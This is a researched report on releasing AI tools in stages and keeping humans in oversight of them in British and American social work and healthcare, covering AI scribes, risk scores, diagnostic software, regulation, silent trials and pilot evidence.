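# Staged rollout and human oversight of AI tools in social work and healthcare

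## The tools in use, and the terms of the debate

Social workers, doctors and nurses spend much of their time recording information, such as what a mother said during a home visit, and making judgements, such as whether a referral needs a response today or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Councils, child protection agencies, hospitals and clinics now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. Some tools draft text, some calculate the likelihood of harm, some read images, and a few act before any professional has looked at the case. Official rules are arriving after the tools are already in use. England got its first national guidance on AI across children's and adult social care on 20 November 2026, according to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026). The guidance is non-statutory, meaning that it advises councils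 but does not bind them.

Staged rollout means releasing a tool in steps, each wider or less supervised than the last, with the people releasing it required to produce evidence before each new step. Human oversight covers all the ways people supervise a tool, including checks on single cases, audits, monitoring and the power to switch it off. Few people object to either in principle. The debate is about how slow the steps should be, how much checking is enough, and whether some decisions should stay with professionals whatever the software can do.

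### Four kinds of tool

An AI transcription tool, which clinicians often call an ambient scribe, records a conversation and drafts a note or assessment from it. In British social work the leading example is Magic Notes, made by Beam. A social worker records a visit, the software turns the speech into text, and a language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, writes a summary with action points in a custom format. Iriss, a Scottish charity for social services research, describes how the worker can then copy the summary into the council's case system. In *Transcribing trust* (2025), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, calls "transcription" a possible misnomer because many of these products also summarise, write reports and support decisions. Parker adds that mistakes in these tasks may be harder to spot than a misheard word.

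A bad note goes into someone's official record, where the next social worker may read it as fact. Some mistakes are inventions. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Christian campaigning charity CARE, mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts. Other mistakes are matters of emphasis. Parker describes a study in which Sam Rickman used language models to produce 30,000 summaries of real case notes from over 600 people, to see whether the person's gender changed the result. Google's Gemma model described Mr Jones as "unable to access the community" but, from the same notes, wrote that Mrs Jones "is able to manage her daily activities". Meta's Llama 3 produced similar summaries for both. Those models are old now, and LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* acknowledges that it is unclear which ones councils use. But councils allot care according to need,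 so a woman could get fewer hours of help than a man with the same needs, even if every sentence in her summary is defensible.

A risk score is a number that estimates, from records, how likely a future harm is. The best-known one in child protection was introduced in 2016 by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody calls the county's hotline about a child, software uses the county's records about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. A call screener sees the score and decides whether to send an investigator. A score that is too high can lead to an investigation of a family that has done nothing wrong, while one that is too low can contribute to closing a call about a child in danger. Scoring people is older than AI, and Iriss notes that actuarial risk tools have long been part of social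 work.

Diagnostic support software analyses signs from a patient's body and suggests what may be wrong, and a professional makes the diagnosis. In hospitals it mostly analyses scans, for instance marking an area of a mammogram for the radiologist to check. A less familiar use is emerging in care homes, where the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) describes a tool for people who cannot say that they are in pain. The software analyses images of the person's face for muscle movements that indicate pain, a carer works through a guided list of behaviours such as movement and vocal sounds, and the software calculates an overall pain score. A score that is too low may leave a resident with advanced dementia in pain and unable to correct the error, while one that is too high may lead to the resident being given drugs they don't need.

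An autonomous tool is one whose output takes effect without a professional reviewing that case. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore) to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can end in blindness. A member of clinic staff photographs the eyes of a patient with diabetes, and the software returns either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to come back in a year. No eye doctor has to review the pictures. A false alarm leads to some worry and an unnecessary appointment, but a missed case can go untreated for a year while the eye gets worse. Social care also uses simpler autonomous tools, such as the sensors listed by the Department of Health and Social Care that switch on the lights when someone gets up in the night. Nobody needs to approve each activation, though a person may fall if the light stays off.

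These categories describe how people use a tool as much as how engineers built it. If a county automatically sent an investigator whenever a score passed a certain level, the scoring tool would become autonomous with no change to its code. A transcription tool is close to autonomous if a worker pastes its notes into the file without reading them.

### How widely agencies use them

The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) provides the best count for English councils. In November 2025 the association, which represents councils, surveyed heads of data or digital in children's services, and 110 of the 151 authorities replied. Of these, 79% said their children's services used AI. Among the 87 AI users, 95% had Microsoft Copilot and 53% (about 46 councils) had Magic Notes. The Magic Notes figure is more informative because councils have to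 buy it separately, whereas Copilot comes with standard Microsoft office software, so staff may have started using it without a deliberate decision. Only 4% of authorities had an AI strategy specific to children's services, although 38% had one for the whole council and 74% had written guidance for staff.

CARE cites an Ada Lovelace Institute count of 85 local authorities using AI transcription tools in social care. The institute also interviewed 39 frontline workers and managers across 17 authorities in England and Scotland, and found that authorities were buying the tools because of money, staff shortages and paperwork (Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*). Researchers at Heriot-Watt University and the firm GoLLM found that almost a third of Scottish councils were piloting or using some form of AI, and that Wales and Northern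 Ireland were at an early stage (LBC's *Scotland leading local government adoption of AI, report finds*).

Use has clearly grown, but it is harder to say by how much. The MJ's *AI use increases but barriers remain* reports that, in an earlier Local Government Association survey, three in ten councils used AI in children's health and social care and more than two in five used it in adults'. Comparing the three in ten with the later 79% would be a mistake, because only a third of councils answered the earlier survey, and the association's *State of the sector* (2025) warns against treating those councils as representative.

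Reported AI use is lower when workers are surveyed instead of councils. Social Work England, the profession's regulator, commissioned a survey of 155 social workers in spring 2025. *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* reports that 40% had used AI at their employer's direction, and 24% had used generative AI (which produces text or images) without any such direction. The sample is small and the fieldwork is about eighteen months old, so the 40% is probably out of date. The 24% still matters because a rollout plan does not stop workers from using ChatGPT on their own initiative. Some focus group participants in the same research knew of personal information being entered into publicly available tools.

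A larger American survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, found more use. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63.5% of 1,179 social workers used AI in their current role. While 29.1% used it for clinical documentation, only 4.2% used it for predictive analytics in risk assessment, which attracts much of the controversy. techUK, the trade body for British technology suppliers, similarly says that most current uses in children's social care are summaries, meeting transcription and searches of existing records.

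Use in healthcare is harder to measure. CARE reports that 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through Accurx, a software platform for practices, but a practice can have the feature and never switch it on. Borah and colleagues found that 61.5% of American social workers in healthcare and medical settings used AI, but that figure covers AI of every kind and excludes doctors and nurses. Still, there is good reason to think that many British clinicians use scribes. Parker recounts that in 2025 NHS England's national chief clinical information officer warned that many such products were in widespread clinical use without meeting NHS rules on data protection and clinical safety.

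These numbers could soon be out of date. The probation service in England and Wales tested and piloted its own transcription tool in 2025 and gave it to every probation officer between February and March 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*. In adult care, the Department of Health and Social Care wrote in September 2026 that many providers had not yet put any AI in place. When the Department for Education asked councils for evidence in March 2026, it admitted in *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026) that it had "limited information" on how practitioners used AI.

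### What the human does

People on every side of this debate talk about keeping a human involved, and they can mean at least four different jobs.

In one arrangement, the professional makes the decision and treats the tool's output as advice to weigh with other considerations, as the Allegheny call screener is supposed to do. Iriss describes a small experiment of this kind, in which 16 Scottish justice social workers tried ChatGPT on a fictional case. They valued it as a "critical friend" that could challenge their assumptions, and one said that knowing a case too well can make a worker's view too narrow.

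Approving each output is a different job, because the tool produces a complete draft and a person signs it off. Human review, in the strict sense, means that a person checks an individual output before it takes effect. In care planning, for example, the Department of Health and Social Care says a member of staff must check any AI-drafted plan for accuracy. One participant at a public workshop on ambient scribes disliked the prospect, picturing GPs signing off notes all day until "they become admin to the AI" (University of Oxford's *Public Workshops to develop Research into Ambient Scribes in General Practice*).

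Someone who makes a decision with an AI tool's advice can start from the case, while someone who approves the tool's output starts from a draft that already looks complete. Either can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should reject it based on their own judgement or the evidence.

With some tools, nobody sees each output, and people instead watch the system as it runs and step in when needed. Acoustic monitoring in care homes works roughly this way. Sensors pick up sounds at night and the system alerts staff to disturbances, so they can make fewer intrusive checks on sleeping residents. Staff must respond to the alerts and also notice when the system has failed, which is hard because a broken sensor, like a quiet night, may produce no alerts.

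Auditing happens afterwards, when someone compares a batch of past outputs with recordings, a professional's own notes, or what later happened to the people concerned. An audit may come too late to help the person in any given case, but it can reveal patterns that are invisible one case at a time. For example, a social worker who checks only Mrs Jones's summary can't see whether the tool would describe a man in similar circumstances differently.

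### Counting a tool's mistakes

Evaluations of tools that flag people rely mainly on three measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition or harm whom the tool doesn't flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.

Suppose a child protection agency receives 10,000 referrals, of which 200 (2%) involve serious harm and 9,800 do not. The agency has a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

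| | Serious harm | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 80% of the 200 true cases, which is 160, and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,800 others, which is 980. The positive predictive value is therefore 160 ÷ 1,140, or about 14%, which means that roughly six in seven flags are for families where there is no serious harm.

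The tool can still be useful. Flagged referrals involve serious harm 14% of the time, compared with 2% for all referrals and about 1 in 220 for unflagged ones. But a screener would be badly wrong to read a flag as "this child is probably in danger", because 86% of flagged referrals don't involve serious harm.

The low figure comes from the rarity of the harm more than from any defect in the software. If the agency used the same tool on a group in which 20% of referrals involved serious harm, it would flag 1,600 true cases and 800 false ones, so two flags in three would be right. A supplier who quotes only sensitivity and specificity therefore leaves out a figure the buyer needs, which is the share of flags that will be right. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The tool in the original example classifies 89.8% of referrals correctly, but a tool that never flagged anybody would classify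 98% correctly.

Where a tool produces a score, the agency also chooses the cut-off. Raising it will generally spare some of the 980 families and add to the 40 missed children; lowering it does the reverse. No calculation settles how many needless investigations are worth one child found, so somebody has to decide that and defend it. (Transcription tools fit this scheme poorly, since a note can be wrong in a dozen ways at once. Evaluators have to count inventions and omissions and judge how serious each one is.)

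### Five positions and three questions

Supporters of staged rollout would let each tool advance only when it passes a gate, meaning a requirement for evidence that everyone agreed on before the step began. Advocates of faster adoption reply that delay also harms people, and that agencies should release useful tools now and fix problems as they appear. Defenders of professional judgement want a named professional to decide every case that affects someone's care, family or liberty, and would write these reserved decisions into law, professional rules or policy. Opponents of risk scores in child protection would keep agencies from scoring families at all, even with careful testing and review. Others would let a tool act alone where it does a narrow task at least as well as a clinician, because compulsory sign-off then adds cost and may add errors.

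A person can hold more than one of these views, for instance by favouring quick release for transcription tools and a ban on tools that score families. Much of the disagreement is about whether the people who review a tool's output catch its errors, whether trials and monitoring find harm early enough to prevent more of it, and who is accountable to the person hurt when a mistake gets through.

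## The case for releasing tools in stages

Supporters of staged rollout argue that some of the harm a bad tool does can't be undone. Even if a county can switch off a scoring tool in an afternoon, it can't give a child back the months in foster care that a wrong score helped to cause. A cancer that software missed may have spread by the time anyone looks again. Advocates of faster adoption stress that delay does harm too, so the disagreement is over which mistakes an agency should risk while it still knows little about the tool. A small release at least limits how many people the tool's mistakes can harm.

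Results from one place are also a poor guide to how a tool will perform in another. An X-ray tool has to work with different scanners and patients in each hospital, and a transcription tool has to handle different accents, forms and habits of speech in each council. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, argues that asking whether a model is safe is necessary but not enough. A hospital also has to ask whether its own staff are using the system safely, for their own purpose.

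People often can't refuse an AI tool used in social work or healthcare the way they can delete a shopping app. A parent under investigation can't switch to another child protection agency, and a patient who arrives unconscious can't choose the software that reads the scan. Supporters of staged release therefore argue that agencies and hospitals owe these people evidence that a tool works before using it on them.

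Staged release also preserves the choice to stop. By the time every team uses a tool, managers may have signed a contract for several years, retrained the staff and cut the jobs of people who did the work before. In a hypothetical example, an agency thinks a tool has a 70% chance of preventing 10 serious harms a year if every team uses it, and a 30% chance of causing 20. Immediate full release would then prevent one harm a year on average (7 minus 6), or two over two years if nobody can reverse it. Releasing the tool to a tenth of teams would prevent only 0.1 harms on average in the first year. But if that year reveals whether the tool prevents or causes harm, the agency can expand a good one and drop a bad one. That would prevent another 7 harms on average in the second year, for a two-year total of 7.1, compared with 2 for immediate full release.

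But if the agency could withdraw a full release just as easily after a year, immediate release would be better, at 8 compared with 7.1. The argument for staged release is therefore strongest where tools are hard to withdraw, and it depends on trials that can distinguish good tools from bad ones.

### Learner plates for software

In Britain, the main official version of the idea comes from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, set up the Commission in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. Alastair Denniston, an NHS eye consultant, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, was his deputy. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

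The Commission's main complaint is that the present system relies too much on examining a device once, before sale. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that this approach suits products that stay the same, but AI products may change quickly and depend on the data and people around them. Some AI products get very little examination even before sale. Many manufacturers declare their own software to be Class I, the lowest-risk category of device, and register it themselves.

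When the MHRA (2026) asked for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026, 761 individuals and organisations replied. HTN reports that 73% disagreed that the current framework is enough to ensure safety and performance standards, and 65% wanted more surveillance after release. Respondents chose to take part and could skip any question, so the 73% does not measure national opinion. They did not all want more caution, and two-thirds of those from industry said the framework restricts innovation, according to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*.

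Staged authorisation would let companies reach patients before full approval in return for accepting tighter control. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposal to the red L-plates that learner drivers in Britain display while they drive with an experienced driver beside them. The MHRA would let a new model into use "under close supervision and tight guardrails", and would grant fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and worked well on real patients.

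Hospitals and practices would do much of the supervision. HTN describes partnerships with healthcare providers that can demonstrate "AI readiness", with additional risk controls and evidence-gathering that counts towards full authorisation. The Commission's *Summary minutes* (2026) define readiness as having the digital infrastructure, governance and skills to use AI safely. Under this arrangement, a hospital would help assess a tool while also being its customer.

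The limits on a learner tool and the standard for passing are less settled. The MHRA's summary does not specify a maximum number of patients, a trial length or a pass mark. When the commissioners discussed accrediting AI-ready providers in March 2026, Denniston stressed that the proposals were not under active development, and members agreed that somebody first had to define "AI readiness" and a "novel" system. They also said early access should not reduce a manufacturer's duty to show that its product is safe and improves patient outcomes.

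The Commission wants monitoring to continue after full approval, throughout a device's working life. It calls for more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report worsening performance, a better Yellow Card scheme (the MHRA's system for reporting problems with medicines and devices) and fines for manufacturers who break the law. ABHI, the trade body for health technology companies, gave a good reason for this in its evidence. Enforcement developed around devices that fail in tangible ways, but software tends to do harm indirectly, through misleading output, users trusting it too much, or drift (a change in accuracy after release). Because there may be no single dramatic failure to report, someone has to keep measuring the software's performance.

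A staged scheme must also deal with updates. Sending a tool back to the first stage after every update would discourage suppliers from improving it, but never doing so would soon leave evidence only for a version that nobody was using. The Commission's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies what it expects to change, how it will control each change and how it will assess the effects. The US Food and Drug Administration already uses such plans, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*.

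The MHRA has been trying out these ideas in AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where regulators and companies work through problems on real products before the rules are final. The pilot began in 2024, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* covers seven case studies from April 2025 to May 2026. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes one set of scenario tests in which the team used monitoring data to trigger a pre-agreed change and then to check that the tool still worked. A third phase will test ways of monitoring devices after release, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). The MHRA has £1.2 million a year for the programme until 2029. The case studies can show whether a monitoring method is workable, but there are too few of them to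 establish that a type of tool is safe across the NHS.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). On staged authorisation, however, it committed only to "exploring" pathways, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), a law firm's analysis, which also notes that no law changes immediately. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026 and a detailed roadmap by spring 2027. A government health bill would also create the power to set up a new licensing regime for devices, including AI, but Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that it leaves the detail to later regulations.

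The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, welcomed the Commission's report, but its response also points to gaps in the plan. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, praised regulation over a product's whole life and guidance on human factors, meaning how people work with equipment. She added that HSSIB had opened an investigation into ambient scribes in hospitals, where the safety implications are "not fully understood". Yet many scribes would never enter the staged route. According to HTN, the MHRA does not currently regulate a product as a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises or drafts letters for a clinician to review. The transcription tools that councils buy for social workers are even further from its remit.

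The other body was the Health Research Authority, which oversees the governance of health research. The HRA (2026) said it had asked the Commission to make clearer when work with AI counts as research. This matters for staging because a hospital that uses a partly proven tool on patients to collect evidence is doing something very like an experiment, and experiments on patients normally need ethical review and often consent. If the hospital calls this ordinary care, patients who could not opt out of the tool become its test group without having agreed to it. The HRA has promised clearer guidance.

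### One tool, from old records to wide release

Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays requested by GPs and moves those with signs of lung cancer to the front of the radiologists' queue. A radiologist still reads every image, and about 1% of the patients turn out to have cancer. The thresholds below are only illustrations. It is more important that the hospital agrees its own thresholds before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to justify counting a near miss as a pass.

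The hospital starts by testing the tool on 20,000 old X-rays from patients whose diagnosis is now known, 200 of whom had cancer. It measures the tool's sensitivity and specificity, overall and by sex, ethnic group and make of scanner. The tool might need 85% sensitivity to pass. With 200 cancers, the hospital can measure sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points either way. If only 30 of the cancers were on images from an older scanner, the margin for that scanner is about 13 points, and the hospital can't say that the tool works on its images. If the tool doesn't pass, the hospital sends it back to its maker.

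Tests on old records tend to give optimistic results, partly because someone has usually cleaned the data. The next step is therefore a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live cases but staff cannot see its output. In *The silent trial* (2022), Jethro Kwong and colleagues described testing a model built to detect blocked urine flow in infants' kidneys. The model had earlier scored 0.90 on the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random child with the condition above a random child without it. In the silent trial it scored 0.50, no better than chance. The children's ages and the format of the images had both shifted. After the team corrected for such changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. The failed model could not have misled clinicians because they had not seen its output.

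For the X-ray tool, the hospital would again measure accuracy, along with the share of images that the software fails to process and the number of flags each day. The tool could move to the next stage if its sensitivity were within 5 points of the earlier figure, fewer than 1% of images failed, and the radiologists could handle the number of flags. A bigger fall in sensitivity would halt the rollout until somebody had explained it. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output suggests that a radiologist missed a cancer. Withholding that output keeps it from influencing the comparison but could delay a patient's treatment by months, so a sensible plan has a clinician from outside the treating team review cases where the software and the radiologist disagree every week.

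Calling a study a "silent trial" guarantees little about what it tested. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), found 75 studies that met their criteria, most of which reported technical scores such as the area under the curve. Far fewer checked the tool's output against what clinicians established about the patients, and researchers paid less attention to how people would use the tool.

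A silent trial can't show how staff react to a tool, because they don't see its output. In a supervised pilot, four radiologists might see the flags for 300 patients while a colleague reads the same images without them. The team measures how often the four follow a flag, how often they are right to overrule one, and whether they take less care over unflagged images. The DECIDE-AI guideline, which Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, lists what researchers should report from small, early trials like this in live patient care. Its 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones cover users and safety as well as accuracy. It doesn't set a minimum standard for performance, so a team can follow it fully when reporting on a bad tool. The condition for moving beyond the pilot might be that no serious harm is traced to the software. If a radiologist missed a cancer and said that the absence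 of a flag had been reassuring, the hospital would pause the pilot and investigate.

A pilot can go smoothly without showing whether patients do better with the tool than without it. If the hospital hired two radiologists in the same month, waiting times would have fallen anyway. In a controlled comparison, researchers randomly assign which weeks (or which hospitals) use the software, then compare the time from X-ray to diagnosis, the number of missed cancers and the number of unnecessary follow-up scans. They should also look separately at patients whose cancers the tool fails to flag, because these patients move down the queue as others move up, and a better average can hide their longer wait. To pass the gate, the tool might have to make the typical diagnosis at least three days faster and keep missed cancers within a margin that everyone agreed on at the start. An independent committee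 checks the figures partway through and stops the trial if patients are clearly faring worse with the tool.

The tool then goes to a few hospitals at a time, each of which does a short silent run on its own scanners. Staff track flags, overrides and confirmed cancers every month, and the next group of hospitals joins only if the last one stayed within the limits. Somebody needs the authority to switch the tool off, and the old queue has to remain usable, because otherwise that authority is of little use. If an update falls outside the agreed change plan, the tool goes back to the silent trial.

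### What a clean pilot can rule out

The 300-patient pilot could end with no serious harm even if the tool sometimes causes it. If the tool seriously harms a proportion *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally ask how large *p* could be before the chance of such a result falls below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

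| Cases in a row with no harm | Harm rate ruled out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | above about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | above about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | above about 1 in 10,000 |

A tool that harms 1 patient in 1,000 has a 74% chance of getting through a 300-patient pilot without harming anyone. If the NHS then used it on 100,000 people, it would harm about 100 of them.

The rule also works only if staff notice every harm. If they notice only half, it takes about 6,000 cases with no observed harm to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. If they notice every harm and there is one, the upper limit rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital needs roughly 4,700 cases to rule out the same rate. Only people who could suffer the harm count towards *n*. Among 3,000 chest X-rays there are about 30 cancers, so even if the tool flagged all of them, it could still miss up to about 10% of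 cancers in the long run.

### Which uses to start with, and whether pilots mislead

Some supporters also propose that human services organisations, a mostly American term for agencies that provide social work, child welfare and similar help, start with lower-risk uses. An agency might begin with software that searches its policy manuals, then add software that drafts notes for a worker to correct, and only later, if at all, consider tools that score families. Staff would learn how the software goes wrong while its mistakes do less harm, and managers would have time to set up audits and a complaints process. techUK has asked for something related, a fast track for low-risk tools and a full route for riskier ones, although its members have an obvious interest in speed.

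It is hard to decide which tools are low-risk enough to release first. Even a transcription tool, whose work looks clerical, could lead to someone getting fewer hours of care if its summary plays down their needs. Lessons from the early tools may also not carry over to later ones. A council that has become good at correcting notes has learned very little about how to interpret a risk score when most of the cases it flags are false alarms.

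A small pilot can detect common harms and limit how many people are affected by rarer ones. If a tool seriously harms 1 patient in 50, a pilot of 300 has a 99.8% chance of revealing it. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the pilot will probably miss the harm, but the tool will harm 0.3 people on average during the pilot and about three in a next stage of 3,000. By the end of that stage, the chance that at least one case has come to light is about 96%, provided that staff recognise such harms and someone adds up the cases from every site. Critics of staged rollout can use the rule of three to argue that pilots are too small to find the rarer harms, yet allow managers to announce that the tool passed. Staging answers this objection only if managers treat a clean pilot as permission for the next stage, rather than for expanding from 300 patients to the whole country.

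The other complaint is that people who volunteer for pilots tend to be enthusiasts. They may check the software's work more carefully than a tired colleague would, or forgive more of its faults. They also get more attention from the supplier. The Commission's plan could make this worse, because it gives AI-ready providers early access, so the first evidence would come from the least typical hospitals. Jennifer Dixon, a member of the Commission and chief executive of the Health Foundation, said when the recommendations came out that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to use and monitor AI at scale.

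Supporters answer that this is a reason to design pilots better. A hospital can choose staff at random instead of asking for volunteers, and a rollout plan can require results from an ordinary, overstretched site before wide release. In March the commissioners also discussed incentives to help less prepared providers catch up, which would slowly narrow the gap between the first sites and the rest. In the meantime, a pilot run by enthusiasts is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds, because if keen staff with the supplier on call can't get good results, a short-handed team probably won't either.

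## The case for faster adoption

Advocates of faster adoption compare a new tool with the service people get today, which already fails many of them. Radiologists overlook some cancers, and call screeners close some calls about children who are in danger. Others wait a long time for an answer. In mid-2025, more than 236,000 people were on national waiting lists for an autism assessment and over 549,000 for an ADHD assessment, according to Practice Business' *How AI Notetaking Could Reduce Admin Pressure*. If a tool could shorten such a queue or catch some of those errors, people suffer avoidable delays or errors during every month that an agency spends testing it.

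Record-keeping takes up a lot of the time that staff could spend on people waiting for help. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues studied five American academic health centres in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026). Before adopting AI scribes, the clinicians who went on to use them spent about 7.4 hours in the electronic record for every 8 hours of scheduled patient time, including 2.7 hours on notes.

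The harm from delaying a tool is harder to see than the harm from using one. An injury caused by a tool can be traced to a particular patient and date, and is often investigated. But if a postponed tool would have caught a cancer, the case looks like any other late diagnosis, and nobody records the delay as a cause. Managers may lose their jobs for approving a bad tool but rarely have to explain putting off a good one. Advocates conclude that agencies are more cautious than they would be if both kinds of harm were equally visible.

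Delaying official approval does not keep AI out of social work, because some social workers already use it on their own initiative. If a council takes a year to approve a secure tool, some of its staff may spend that year typing case details into an insecure one.

### Ministers, managers and staff

When ministers launched England's guidance in November 2026, they talked mostly about saving time. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), Alison McGovern, the minister for social care, complained of "endless paperwork" and said AI could return the focus to caring. Josh MacAlister, the children's minister, said no technology could replace a brilliant social worker, but less administration would mean more time listening to children. Sara McClinton, the department's chief social worker, expects better outcomes for adults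 too.

Councils that have tried the tools are often more enthusiastic. Ray Ballman, the Swindon councillor responsible for adult social care, called Magic Notes a "game-changer". Grace Lynch, a director at the same council, said it had exceeded her expectations for accuracy, speed and staff satisfaction. Clinicians can become attached to these tools as well. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe interviews with ten American clinicians who had used a scribe. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if their employer took it away. (The ten used it for most or all of their appointments, so they were probably among its keener users.)

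None of these people wants to release tools without safeguards, and McClinton said that adoption should be safe and responsible. But the government is encouraging wide use based on local pilots, so what those pilots measured is important.

### What Swindon measured

The government's main example is a pilot of an AI tool in Swindon's adult social care department. The Department of Health and Social Care says the tool cut administrative time by 63%. It also says the average conversation for a Care Act assessment, in which a social worker finds out what care an adult needs, fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes, and the write-up fell from 4 hours to 1.5 hours.

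The pilot was small and is now more than two years old. According to Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024), 19 social workers and a leadership support officer used Magic Notes in 184 meetings between April and July 2024, or about nine meetings each. The council compared times before and after staff started using the tool, and mentions no control group. It also reports the new length of the conversation as 35 minutes, not 30.

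The 63% figure appears to come from the write-up result, because the 2.5 hours saved are 62.5% of the original four. If so, it covers only write-ups, not all of a social worker's administration. The four-hour starting point is also uncertain, because Beam, the supplier, says in *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* that write-ups used to take "up to four hours". If four hours was the maximum rather than the average, the true saving was smaller.

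Beam calls the evaluation "independent" but doesn't name an evaluator. Think Digital Partners' *In the Spotlight* attributes it to Swindon council, which used baseline time studies and practitioner surveys. The council had no obvious reason to overstate the benefits of a product it was paying for, but it was also Beam's partner in the project and later signed a further six-month contract.

Other councils have produced similar figures using similar methods. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin* reports that practitioners in a pilot of 20 staff said they each saved around 11 hours a week. Kent County Council's pilot, with 29 staff, did have a named outside evaluator, Unity Insights, according to Beam.

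A shorter write-up is a gain if it is accurate, but a shorter conversation may not be. During the conversation, a woman with arthritis can explain that she washes herself every morning but has to sit down halfway through. Some of the 55 minutes that Swindon saved may have been pauses while the social worker took notes, and losing those does no harm, but some may have been time that a proud person needed to admit that they had stopped cooking.

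Staff favour the first explanation. In Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, social workers who used Magic Notes reported "far better engagement" with people, because they could stop thinking about taking notes. But Swindon's published results include nothing from the people assessed, and don't show whether they received more or less care than similar people had before. Without that information, the shorter conversation shouldn't count as a benefit to them.

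In the Swindon pilot, several social workers with dyslexia, visual impairments or a first language other than English said the tool had made their work easier, a benefit that an average across all staff would hide. One dyslexic worker said it reduced confusion and anxiety.

The government's other example is a tool that saves time by answering questions. Geraldine Jinks has worked for Peterborough City Council for 35 years and knows a lot about equipment that helps people live at home. Colleagues asked her so many questions that she struggled to finish her own work (Jones, 2025, *Leader Dennis Jones's column*). The council worked with the company Datnexa to build "Hey Geraldine", a chatbot based on her knowledge.

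In a six-week trial, staff had 1,200 conversations with the chatbot, which Rayo's *Peterborough City Council has turned years of expert knowledge* equates to over 300 hours of saved time. That total is 1,200 multiplied by the 15 minutes that the government says each interaction saved. It is about right if each answer replaced a conversation with Jinks, but too high if staff asked the chatbot questions they would never have taken to her. The council's next step is a version that residents can use themselves. The staff trial is weak evidence for that version, because an occupational therapist can recognise a bad suggestion from the chatbot, but a resident may follow it and buy the wrong equipment.

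### What randomised trials found

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Compared with the control group, doctors with Nabla reduced their time per note by 9.5% and those with DAX by 1.7%, though the DAX result could easily be chance.

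Burnout scores improved by about 7% with either AI scribe, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm the improvement. The doctors reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and there was one mild safety event.

Afshar and Baumann's trial at UW Health in Wisconsin gave 66 clinicians a scribe made by Abridge in three waves. Start times were random, so clinicians still waiting served as the comparison for those who had started (a stepped-wedge design). With outliers removed, the scribe saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day, but the reduction in work outside normal hours was not statistically significant. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment rose slightly, but not significantly,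 according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

Rotenstein and colleagues studied far more clinicians and had a comparison group, though they did not randomise anyone. Of the 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 received a scribe. Relative to the others, they spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per 8 hours of scheduled patient time, a reduction of about 10%. Again, work outside normal hours did not change significantly.

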